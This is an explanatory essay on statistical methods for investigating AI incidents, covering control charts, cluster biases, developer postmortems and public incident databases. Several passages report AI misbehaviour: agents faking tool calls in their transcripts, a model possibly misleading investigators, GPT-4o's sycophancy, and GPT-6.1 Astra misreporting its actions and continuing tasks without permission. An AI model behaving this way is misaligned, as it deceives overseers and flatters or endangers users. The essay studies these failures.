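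The records may also be inaccurate. METR traced 100 random messages from the board and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the activity there. But at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained tool calls that the agents had faked. The fakes that METR noticed were small tests. If attackers were more likely than other agents to alter their transcripts, the records of cases would be less reliable than those of controls, a problem that Wacholder and colleagues warn against. There was also so much text that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

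The terms of access limited the inquiry as well. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They could ask for data but not retrieve it themselves, and they could not replay the research model's runs because OpenAI had deactivated the model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed at most thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions.

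The agreed scope covered June 26 to July 13 and seven questions, most of them about what the agents did and why. It did not include whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents, the question for which an investigator most needs a baseline. METR's agreement with Anthropic about the four incidents there is broader. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets employees share confidential information. It also includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, where METR could look for harmless runs to use as controls.

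## Had the system's behavior changed when the incident happened?

Transcripts from before and after an incident can also show whether the system used to behave differently. Suppose an assistant recommends a wrong dose three days after an update. The update may not be the cause, since wrong doses may have been just as common before it. To find out, the developer needs the rate of wrong doses over time. The standard tool is Shewhart's control chart, which helps distinguish the ordinary variation of a stable process from the effect of an identifiable change.

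### Charting a rate

Say the developer samples 20,000 conversations a day, and over the past two months reviewers have found some mistake about doses in 0.5 percent of them. (The figures are invented.) To make a chart, the developer plots each day's rate, draws a center line at the long-run average p̄, and adds limits at

p̄ ± 3√(p̄(1 − p̄)/n),

where n is that day's sample. Here the limits are 0.35 and 0.65 percent. On a Sunday with a sample of only 5,000, they widen to 0.20 and 0.80 percent. A rate of 0.7 percent would therefore be a signal on a weekday and unremarkable on that Sunday.

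A stable process crosses these limits on about one day in 370, so false alarms are rare, but the chart reacts slowly to small changes. If the true rate rose to 0.6 percent, each day would have an 18 percent chance of crossing the upper limit, and the developer would wait five or six days on average for the first crossing. Many control chart users add a second rule, such as investigating any run of eight days on the same side of the center line. A stable process has a 1 in 128 chance of producing such a run in a given eight days. After a rise to 0.6 percent, there would be about a three in four chance that the next eight days would all fall above the line.

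The formula assumes that every conversation has the same chance of going wrong, which is never quite true. In a small sample the error hardly matters. But if the developer measured all of an assistant's 100 million daily conversations, the limits would be 0.498 and 0.502 percent, and the ordinary difference between Monday's users and Sunday's would set off an alarm nearly every week. In 2002 the statistician David Laney proposed widening the limits according to how much the rate has actually varied from day to day.

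### Events too rare for a daily chart

If a harmful output occurs once every few weeks, a daily chart is almost all zeros, so it is more useful to plot the number of conversations between one event and the next. Plotting the days between events also works if traffic is steady. If traffic doubles, the number of days between events halves on average, even though the system hasn't changed.

When each conversation goes wrong with probability p, the chance that the next event arrives within k conversations is

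1 − (1 − p)^k ≈ 1 − e^(−kp).

If an event occurs in one in a million conversations and a product has 50,000 conversations a day, events will be 20 days apart on average. About one gap in ten will be shorter than two days, so two events that close together are only weak evidence that the system's behavior has changed. Two events within half an hour are much stronger evidence, because only about one gap in 1,000 would be that short.

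The same formula shows how long a developer must wait before claiming that a fix worked. At the old rate, 60 days without an event would still happen 5 percent of the time, so a month without one after a fix is weak evidence that it worked.

### Seven events when two were expected

For events that happen a few times a week, weekly counts are simplest. If the events are independent and the rate is stable, the counts follow a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ events a week, the probability of exactly k is

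e^(−λ) λ^k / k!.

Suppose that a coding agent deletes the wrong file about twice a week across all its users, and that one week it does so seven times. The probabilities of zero to six deletions add up to

0.135 + 0.271 + 0.271 + 0.180 + 0.090 + 0.036 + 0.012 = 0.995,

and more exactly to 0.9955. The chance of seven or more is therefore about 0.0045, or one week in 220. For a single behavior that the developer had already decided to watch, that is good evidence of a change.

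But a developer may watch 200 behaviors. If each averages two events a week and the system hasn't changed, the expected number of alarms is still 200 × 0.0045 = 0.9, or about one a week. In 60 percent of weeks, at least one behavior will reach seven events. Someone who sees only the chart for that behavior will greatly overestimate its significance.

One remedy is to raise the threshold to nine events, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a given week below 5 percent but also misses more real changes. If an update tripled the rate of wrong deletions to six a week, the higher threshold would cut the chance of an alarm in a given week from 39 to 15 percent.

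It is usually better to keep the threshold at seven and check the same behavior again the following week. Five events are enough in the second week, because the developer is then testing a single behavior chosen in advance. A behavior whose rate hasn't changed reaches five 5 percent of the time, and one whose rate has tripled does so 71 percent of the time. Together, the two steps produce about one false alarm every 20 weeks, as the threshold of nine does, but they have a 28 percent chance of catching the tripled rate. Waiting delays the finding by a week, which may be too long if the behavior is dangerous.

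### Clusters that someone noticed first

Often there is no chart, and an investigation begins because somebody noticed a run of bad outputs. The investigator then has to judge how unlikely the run was, which depends on how many other runs would have attracted the same attention.

If a system averages two events a week, the chance of seven or more in a particular week is 0.45 percent. The chance of at least one such calendar week in a year is 21 percent, or about 49 percent if any seven consecutive days count. Such weeks are also more likely to turn up when many customers use the same system. If a company sells its agent to 10,000 businesses and each averages two events a week, about 45 of them will see seven or more in any given week, and each of those could sincerely report that its agent had started behaving erratically.

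Courts have faced this problem in trials of nurses and doctors whose patients died in unusual numbers. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for Britain's Royal Statistical Society, explains how investigators can unintentionally create such a cluster. In its example, 1,000 events are scattered at random over a year. The chance that a particular day has eight or more events is below 1 percent, but the chance that at least one day has that many is above 93 percent.

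The choice of period can mislead even when no one has searched for the worst week. In one hospital that Green and colleagues describe, most deaths happened in the morning, when the most nurses were on duty. More deaths would therefore normally happen during a full-time nurse's shifts than outside them. Similarly, if an AI company compares an assistant's weekday conversations after an update with weekend conversations before it, the update may seem to have changed what users ask.

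The choice of definition can distort the comparison more. Green and colleagues imagine a ward where deaths rise from 100 to 200 a year for reasons unconnected with a newly hired nurse. Fair reviewers would call 10 percent of the deaths suspicious, which gives 10 before the nurse arrived and 20 after. But reviewers who know whom they are investigating might call 5 percent of the earlier deaths suspicious and 15 percent of the later ones. The counts would then be 5 and 30, a sixfold rise instead of a doubling.

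An AI developer can easily repeat this mistake. After a chatbot encourages a user's delusion, reviewers will read new transcripts with delusions in mind and flag replies that they would have passed a month earlier. The report's remedy is blinding, which here would mean that reviewers label old and new transcripts in one shuffled pile with the dates removed.

The Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk went to prison partly because of such errors. At her trial in 2003, a witness put the probability of so many deaths on her shifts at 1 in 342 million. The witness had multiplied the p-values from three hospitals. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if only chance is involved. Multiplying p-values makes any long series of tests look damning, since even ten unremarkable p-values of 0.5 multiply to less than 1 in 1,000. According to Green and colleagues, the true probability may have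 been as high as 1 in 25. The rise in deaths also coincided with a decision to move babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to de Berk's kind of ward. A court acquitted her in 2010.

Monitoring can still be useful. Harold Shipman, an English doctor, may have killed as many as 250 patients, and statisticians have argued that routine charts of death rates would have revealed the problem years earlier. Such charts use a period and a definition chosen before the deaths occurred. When someone investigating AI incidents has only a cluster that was noticed afterward, they can come closest to this by writing down the definition and the comparison, setting aside the events that prompted the inquiry, and testing the suspicion on other data.

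### The GPT-4o update

Investigators have traced several AI incidents to a definite change. In each case, the developer had been comparing the new system with the old one, but the comparison did not reveal the fault.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

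OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's comparisons before the launch. OpenAI tested the new model on questions about subjects such as math and coding, and ran safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those of users who kept the old one. The results looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users seemed to like it.

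None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. The ratings were a particularly poor substitute because OpenAI's update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the model's training signals. Since the model was trained partly to win approval, its good ratings were weak evidence that it deserved them. OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have made the model sycophantic when combined.

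OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the old model the next day, which took about 24 hours. That was sensible for users, but the two fixes came so close together that it is hard to tell from the traffic how much each one helped. OpenAI's account doesn't include the rate of sycophantic replies before or after the update. An investigator could measure both rates by running the two versions on the same stored conversations. Both versions were in use during the rollout and the rollback, so the date of an incident from those days may not identify the version involved.

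### The edit to Grok's prompt

The change to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was much simpler. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone edited the system prompt of the version that replies to posts on X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said the edit was unauthorized and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

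In this case the safeguard was a review that compared each proposed prompt with the current one. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit bypassed this review. To detect such an edit, a program has to compare the prompt in use with the last approved one, and monitoring the replies would be a useful second check. xAI promised to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock and began publishing Grok's prompts. In February, xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

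The timing and content of the edit are convincing evidence that it caused the South Africa replies, but weaker evidence that it caused anything else Grok said that week. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok had also questioned the Holocaust death toll, and that xAI had not said whether the edit was responsible. xAI later said it was. An edit that directs a model to one topic need not affect its answers on another. Asking Grok about the death toll a few hundred times, with and without the edit, would have tested xAI's explanation.

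### Anthropic's serving faults

In 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment Willison recorded, that the model was a file that never changed, that every server ran the same software, and that the company saw nowhere "drift could happen." A year later, the software around the model files had changed, though the files were still fixed.

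Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults. From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 made the error far more common, and in the worst hour of August 31 it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests (InfoQ, 2025). In late August, two other faults began to corrupt the selection of tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in English replies.

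The share of users affected was larger than the share of requests. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", meaning a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got a string of poor replies while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18 percent.

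Anthropic had compared Claude's scores on benchmarks and safety tests, but these missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

A made-up failure rate shows why an average hides such a fault. Say that 5 percent of normal requests fail and 10 percent of misrouted ones do. The table gives the number of requests needed in each of two equal groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold:

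| Comparison | Failure rates | Requests per group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic before and after, 0.8% misrouted | 5% and 5.04% | 4.7 million |
| All traffic before and after, 16% misrouted | 5% and 5.8% | 12,500 |
| Normal and misrouted requests | 5% and 10% | 430 |

If the developer records which server handled each request, a few hundred graded replies per group are enough. Even then, one of the token faults would have been hard to find, because it depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could fail once and then work.

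### Three changes that looked like one decline

Something similar happened in 2026. Users complained for weeks that Claude had become worse, and Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a senior director at the chipmaker AMD who wrote that it could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering." Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its products. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and added word limits to the system prompt. By the company's dates, the changes overlapped as follows:

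| Dates in 2026 | Changes in effect |
|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | Less reasoning |
| March 26 to April 6 | Less reasoning, deleted reasoning |
| April 7 to 9 | Deleted reasoning |
| April 10 to 15 | None |
| April 16 to 19 | Word limits |

Comparing March with February would mix two of the changes, and comparing late April with early April would give three different answers depending on the day. None of the three changes was in effect on April 12, so an investigator could not blame them for an incident in a session that began that day. But the April 10 fix came in a new version of the program, so the investigator would need to check which version the user was running.

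At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its tests didn't reproduce the problem. Its staff had missed the deletion bug because of two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only on internal servers. The word limits had passed several weeks of testing. The company found a 3 percent drop on one test only after it removed lines of the prompt one by one and used a broader set of tests.

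The raw Claude API, which developers use to build their own products, was unaffected, so it is a natural control. If complaints had risen equally among API users, the cause would more likely have been the model, the servers or public mood.

### When the old baseline no longer applies

A baseline describes the system that produced the data. If the developer changes the model, the prompt or the routing, the old rate may still be right, but somebody has to measure it again before using it to judge a new incident. An unannounced change is worse because the investigator doesn't know the rate needs to be measured again.

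A product name doesn't reliably identify the model that answered a request. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Anyone measuring Fable 5 on such requests would have measured a mixture of two models. After complaints, Anthropic made the switch to Claude Opus 4.8 visible.

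A change in what users ask about can raise the failure rate of an unchanged system. Suppose that 1 percent of an assistant's conversations concern children's medicine and 0.5 percent of those go wrong, compared with 0.01 percent of all others. The overall failure rate is about 0.015 percent. In flu season, questions about children's medicine rise to 4 percent of traffic, and the overall rate doubles to 0.030 percent. To check for this, the developer can apply the current failure rate for each kind of conversation to the old mix of traffic, a method that epidemiologists call standardization. Here the result is 0.015 percent again, so the assistant has not become worse, although it is harming more people.

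News coverage can also change the mix of requests. If thousands of people read about a strange output and try to reproduce it, the rate of such outputs will rise just after the incident, even if the system has not changed.

A developer can easily miss a slow rise by comparing each model only with its predecessor. If every release raises the rate of some behavior by 15 percent and the alarm is set to trigger at a 20 percent increase, the rate will double in five releases without triggering it. The developer can catch the rise by also comparing each release with one fixed old version.

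OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's replies, which did not seem alarming at the time. Its use rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI compared the personalities that users could select. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of replies but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, a rate about 78 times as high as in other replies. OpenAI traced this to a training reward that favored goblin metaphors. Mentions in GPT-5.4's replies fell after OpenAI retired the personality in March, but this was because the product had changed, not the model.

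### Change logs, staged releases and A/B tests

Green and colleagues describe a case in which deaths rose on an English neonatal ward and staff came under suspicion. A statistician identified the date when the rate went up, and a neonatologist recognized it as the date when the hospital had changed its supplier of milk formula. An AI investigator can do the same with a change log. A large developer may change something every day, so the log will list a possible cause for nearly any date. An investigator who estimates the date from the data before reading the log has less freedom to choose a change they already suspect. The evidence that a change caused the harm is stronger if the harm is concentrated in the traffic it affected and stops when the developer reverses the change.

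Staged releases and A/B tests produce better evidence because the old and new versions run at the same time, so flu season, news stories and weekends affect both groups of users. In an A/B test, the developer also assigns users at random, so the groups should differ only by chance. The groups in a staged release may differ from the start if the new version goes first to volunteers or one country.

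Sample size limits what either method can detect. A developer needs about 2,300 conversations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a behavior has doubled from 1 to 2 percent of conversations. If the behavior has doubled from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the developer needs about 235,000 in each group. Rarer harms take longer to assess, even on a large service. If a service has 100 million conversations a day and an update reaches 1 percent of them, a harm that occurs once in a million conversations would appear in the updated group about once a day, or twice a day if the update doubled the rate. Telling those rates apart reliably would take more than two weeks.

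Even a very large test will miss a behavior that nobody measures, as happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI promised afterwards to let problems such as deception block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. In September 2026 it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had regressed on deception and on seeking authorization, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. The model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission.

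## What can public incident databases say about how common a failure is?

Outsiders rarely learn what is in a developer's logs and internal tests, so they usually search a public incident database to find out whether a failure has happened before. The two best known are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both consist mainly of news reports, so their counts are limited evidence of how common a failure is.

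### How an event becomes an entry

Volunteers supply the AI Incident Database with news articles and some court filings, academic papers and social media posts, and human editors merge reports about the same event into one entry. People are asked to submit an event even if they doubt that it qualifies. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database in 2026, it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most contributors appear to submit what they come across in their ordinary reading, so the reading habits of about a hundred people strongly affect what the database contains.

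The OECD monitor is automated. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each AI-related group as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to harm) or neither. Another model compares new entries with old ones to catch duplicates. The monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days, so a later article, such as one about a lawsuit, is likely to become a separate entry.

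Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which also had 5,312 hazards. Both collections probably draw on much the same news, so the sixfold gap in incidents mostly reflects how each one gathers and groups reports. By December 5, 2026, the OECD listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards.

What counts as one entry varies even within a single database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes translation software that can make the same gender-biased error for huge numbers of users, which the database records as a single entry. But crashes involving the same model of car often get separate entries, sometimes with no technical details to tell them apart. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) lists the main fields of an entry, which include the date, a description,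 the alleged developer and the harmed parties, but not the number of people who used the system.

### Three quantities in one count

The expected number of entries about a failure is a product:

entries = exposure × rate of harm × chance that a harm reaches the database.

If a database's entries about a chatbot rise from 20 to 60 in a year, the chatbot may have become three times as dangerous, three times as many people may have used it, or journalists may have become three times as likely to report its failures. Entries would also triple if all three factors rose by about 44 percent.

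Most harms have little chance of reaching an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters: somebody has to detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, record it and report it, and the database has to pick up the report and accept it as in scope. If each filter let through half of the harms that reached it, only one in 64 would become an entry. The real chances vary widely. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user can go viral within hours. A credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never appear in any database, although it harms far more people.

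Incident counts can't be used to rank companies or countries. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found 39 entries in the AI Incident Database for Tesla and 20 for OpenAI. These counts aren't adjusted for miles driven or messages sent, so they don't show that Tesla's systems are twice as dangerous. In another repository, 46.9 percent of incidents were in the United States and 5.9 percent in China, which probably reflects the repository's sources more than differences between the two countries.

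Trends over time have the same problem. TIME reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and noted that part of the rise came from growing media coverage. The database can also add to that coverage. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model" in early 2026, and four days later *The Guardian* reported the claim as a study's finding. In its next roundup, the AI Incident Database (2026) noted that deepfake scams were still prominent in the press and so among its new entries.

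The OECD tries to correct for press attention by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI-related news events. In January, OECD (2026) reported that incidents were rising while this ratio was stable, and according to the monitor's website, the ratio has now fallen. Dividing by news events removes the effect of general growth in AI coverage, but the number of news events doesn't measure how many opportunities there were for harm. If many stories about chip prices appeared in one month, the ratio would fall even if chatbots were no safer.

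Companies could supply much better data, but they have a strong reason not to. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a company's written record of harms can become evidence against it in court. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies and governments would share their own records, but concedes that after eight years they largely have not. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it does not require the authorities to combine or publish the reports, so new legal duties will help the public less than one might expect.

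### Miles, hiring decisions and patients

Self-driving cars are the exception, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. US rules require companies to report certain crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reports of injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mileage rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 reports per million miles.

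Even this denominator is an estimate. The researchers had no industry total for all of 2025, so they took the mileage of Waymo, the largest operator, and scaled it up using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49 and 68 percent. Using 49 percent alone would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4, and 68 percent would give about 7.5. Both are lower than the 2024 rate, so we can be more confident that the rate fell than of how much it fell.

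Santoro argues that exposure in hiring is the number of decisions that AI influenced, not the number of employers that use screening software. Almost every large employer uses it, but neither employers nor vendors have to report the number of decisions. Exposure to deepfakes has no agreed unit. It could be counted as the number of fake files made, the number of people who saw them or the number of settings in which one could do harm.

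Healthcare is the hardest case, in Santoro's view, because AI affects a patient's care at several levels at once. Santoro offers three candidate denominators. To see how much the choice matters, suppose a hospital records eight adverse outcomes linked to AI in a month (the figures are invented):

| Denominator | Count in the month | Adverse outcomes per million |
|---|---|---|
| Model inferences: every output, whether or not anyone sees it | 2,000,000 | 4 |
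| AI-assisted decisions: a clinician responds to a recommendation | 40,000 | 200 |
| Patient encounters in which any AI system is active | 10,000 | 800 |

The rate per inference can fall without any patient becoming safer, for example if the vendor generates more background risk scores that nobody reads. The rate per encounter is the easiest to approximate from existing records, but an encounter where AI sorted the appointment list counts the same as one where it suggested the diagnosis. The rate per decision is the most closely tied to when AI affects care. Most health records don't yet mark which decisions involved AI, but better logging could fix that.

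None of these rates would show that AI caused the harm, since some patients would have done badly anyway. To show that, the rates would have to be compared with those for similar care given without AI. Santoro also wants the denominator broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because a system can fail one group of patients even when its average rate looks acceptable.

### A method for incomplete data

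Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to estimate trends from whatever is public. The analyst first fills in the four blanks of a monitoring question (who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period), then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods. Each estimate gets a tier:

1. Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
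2. A combination of partial sources, such as surveys and web traffic.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. Abstention, when the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result. With H for harm and E for exposure, the trend in harm per exposure is

ln[(H₂/H₁) / (E₂/E₁)],

which is negative if harm grew more slowly than exposure. Combined with the trend in exposure itself, it gives four trajectories:

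| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The labels describe only direction, so a "mitigating" harm can be enormous and still growing, as long as use grows faster. If the data can't establish both directions, the harm is "unclassifiable". The researchers gave that label to AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and deepfake investment scams. For the scams, the FBI received about 48,000 complaints about investment fraud of all kinds in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but the researchers found no count of the attempts that failed. The complaints also cover only a small part of the harm. In one set of surveys, only 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau.

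### Chatbots and self-harm

The main worked example compares how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support in 2024 and in 2025:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Individual cases in the monitor after cleaning | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
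| Estimated exposed conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share of exposed conversations | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The researchers estimate that the chance of a harmful response fell by 44 percent, but someone who looked only at the databases would conclude that the danger had risen six- to tenfold.

Of the 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database, six described individual people, three reported safety tests and three were composite stories about a wider problem. A language model estimated how many harms each entry covered, and the total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025, up from two the year before. Two of the composite stories accounted for nearly all of that increase. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. That figure counts exposed users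 rather than harmful responses, so the total can't serve as a lower bound on harm. The six individual cases do give a lower bound, if the reports are accurate.

The estimates in the millions came from elsewhere. The researchers took ChatGPT's weekly users, the US share of them (about 18 percent) and ChatGPT's share of traffic to AI chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent of weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For January 2024, that is

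34,000,000 × 0.0015 = 51,000 people a week.

Adding up the weeks gives 4 million conversations for 2024 and 12 million for 2025. The estimate uses 0.15 percent throughout, so the tripling reflects only the growth in users. The method could not have detected a change in how often people bring suicidal thoughts to a chatbot.

The researchers based the harmful share on the failure rates of ChatGPT's default model on OpenAI's tests. They put the rate at about 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. OpenAI had chosen the test conversations for their difficulty, so the total of 4 million is probably far too high. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the test conversations in both years, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, but the trend would be the same.

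The yearly averages also don't show when the improvement began. On these figures, it began in August 2025, so an investigator should compare an incident from June with the 60 percent figure, not the 33 percent average for the year.

Mengesha and colleagues classify the trajectory as mitigating, with medium confidence. They assumed, as a rough judgment, that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew random values within those margins. This gave 58.6 percent for mitigating, 31.6 percent for unclassifiable and 9.8 percent for escalating. The method moves weight to "unclassifiable" whenever the direction of a trend is in doubt, so these figures are not plain probabilities. Without that adjustment, the same assumptions give about an 82 percent chance that harm per exposure fell and 14 percent that it rose, with the rest too close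 to call.

### Do ChatGPT's figures hold for other chatbots?

This assumes that other chatbots have the same share of at-risk users and the same failure rates as ChatGPT. The assumption matters more each year, since ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80 to 60 percent over the two years. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot, by May 2026. Companion apps such as Character.AI are much smaller, but their makers design them to agree with the user, and they are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the widely reported suicides.

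Nobody outside the companies can check the assumption directly, but it is possible to work out how wrong it would have to be. Say that other chatbots had 20 percent of users in 2024 and 40 percent in 2025, which slightly exaggerates the shift:

| Assumption about other chatbots | Harmful share, 2024 | Harmful share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as ChatGPT | 60% | 33% |
| No improvement: still 60% in 2025 | 60% | 44% |
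| No improvement, and three times as many at-risk conversations per user | 60% | 51% |
| As above, but worsening to 73% in 2025 | 60% | 60% |

The harmful share falls even if no other company improved. The fall would disappear only if other chatbots had both many more at-risk conversations per user and a rising failure rate. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the share fell for chatbots as a group, provided that ChatGPT improved as much in real use as on the tests. But the average can't serve as a baseline for an incident on a companion app, because it contains almost no information about companion apps.

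### A check against mandatory reports

Researchers can rarely use public data to test how well an incident database tracks the actual trend in a harm. They can for self-driving car collisions in California, because companies that test these cars on the state's public roads must report every collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with incidents in the AI Incident Database.

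They borrowed their approach from epidemic surveillance and sorted each month into one of six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, or rare and mitigated. They did this once with the database and once with the DMV reports. The phases agreed in 15.3 percent of the 85 months compared, while chance alone would have produced 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

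κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, and allowing for late news reports raised it to 0.20 at best.

The two sources could not agree in 46 of the 85 months, because the database had no incident in those months and the DMV phases never included "no evidenced occurrence". In the other 39 months, kappa would be about 0.15 if the DMV phases were distributed as they were across all 85, which is still poor. The database series also included crashes of driver-supervised Teslas and incidents outside California, so the comparison is a slightly unfair test of the database as a record of California's driverless cars. But an investigator who relied on the database would face the same mismatch.

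Abraham and colleagues also divided the number of incidents in the database by the miles that companies reported to the DMV. The number of incidents was roughly flat and the rate per mile appeared to fall, but the p-value was 0.27, so the data are also compatible with no change in the rate.

In a conference summary of their work, Abraham and colleagues report that expert reading of the database found boundaries that the statistics had missed. They identified two turning points: the arrival of cars from the company Cruise in June 2022 and their withdrawal in October 2023. The nearest shifts in the DMV data came six months and two months earlier, in December 2021 and August 2023. The match is loose, and the readers already knew the industry's history. A convincing test would give the entries to several panels of experts who had not seen the DMV data and compare their answers. The turning points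 also mark changes in how many cars were on the road rather than in how safely each one drove.

There are no mandatory reports of deepfake incidents to compare with. Abraham and colleagues analyzed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, using Google searches to adjust for media attention. They estimated exposure by counting the "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake tools. The adjusted series jumped in March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed 0.43 standard deviations above its average for the remaining 43 months. The jump still appeared when they varied their settings, such as how quickly stars lost weight in the count as they aged.

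That makes it a robust feature of the data. But a star shows that somebody bookmarked a tool, not that anyone made a deepfake with it, and paid services get no stars. The researchers say the result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools. They also used their judgment to label the new phase. Their six-phase rule gave "endemic and mitigated", but they chose "unmitigated" because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk structurally.

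### Comparing shares of reports

Drug regulators have long worked with reports that lack a denominator. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, but nobody knows how many people took each drug. According to *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (2025), such reports can't provide true rates, so analysts use disproportionality analysis. They check whether a side effect makes up a larger share of reports about one drug than of reports about all others.

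The same calculation works for AI products. Suppose a database holds 500 reports about chatbots, and an investigator suspects that chatbot X is unusually likely to encourage self-harm (the figures are invented):

| | Self-harm reports | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | a = 18 | b = 42 |
| All other chatbots | c = 44 | d = 396 |

The proportional reporting ratio, which Evans, Waller and Davis described in 2001, is

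PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = (18/60) ÷ (44/440) = 3.

Self-harm makes up 30 percent of the reports about X and 10 percent of the reports about other chatbots, a ratio of 3. The 95 percent interval for that ratio runs from about 1.9 to 4.8, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

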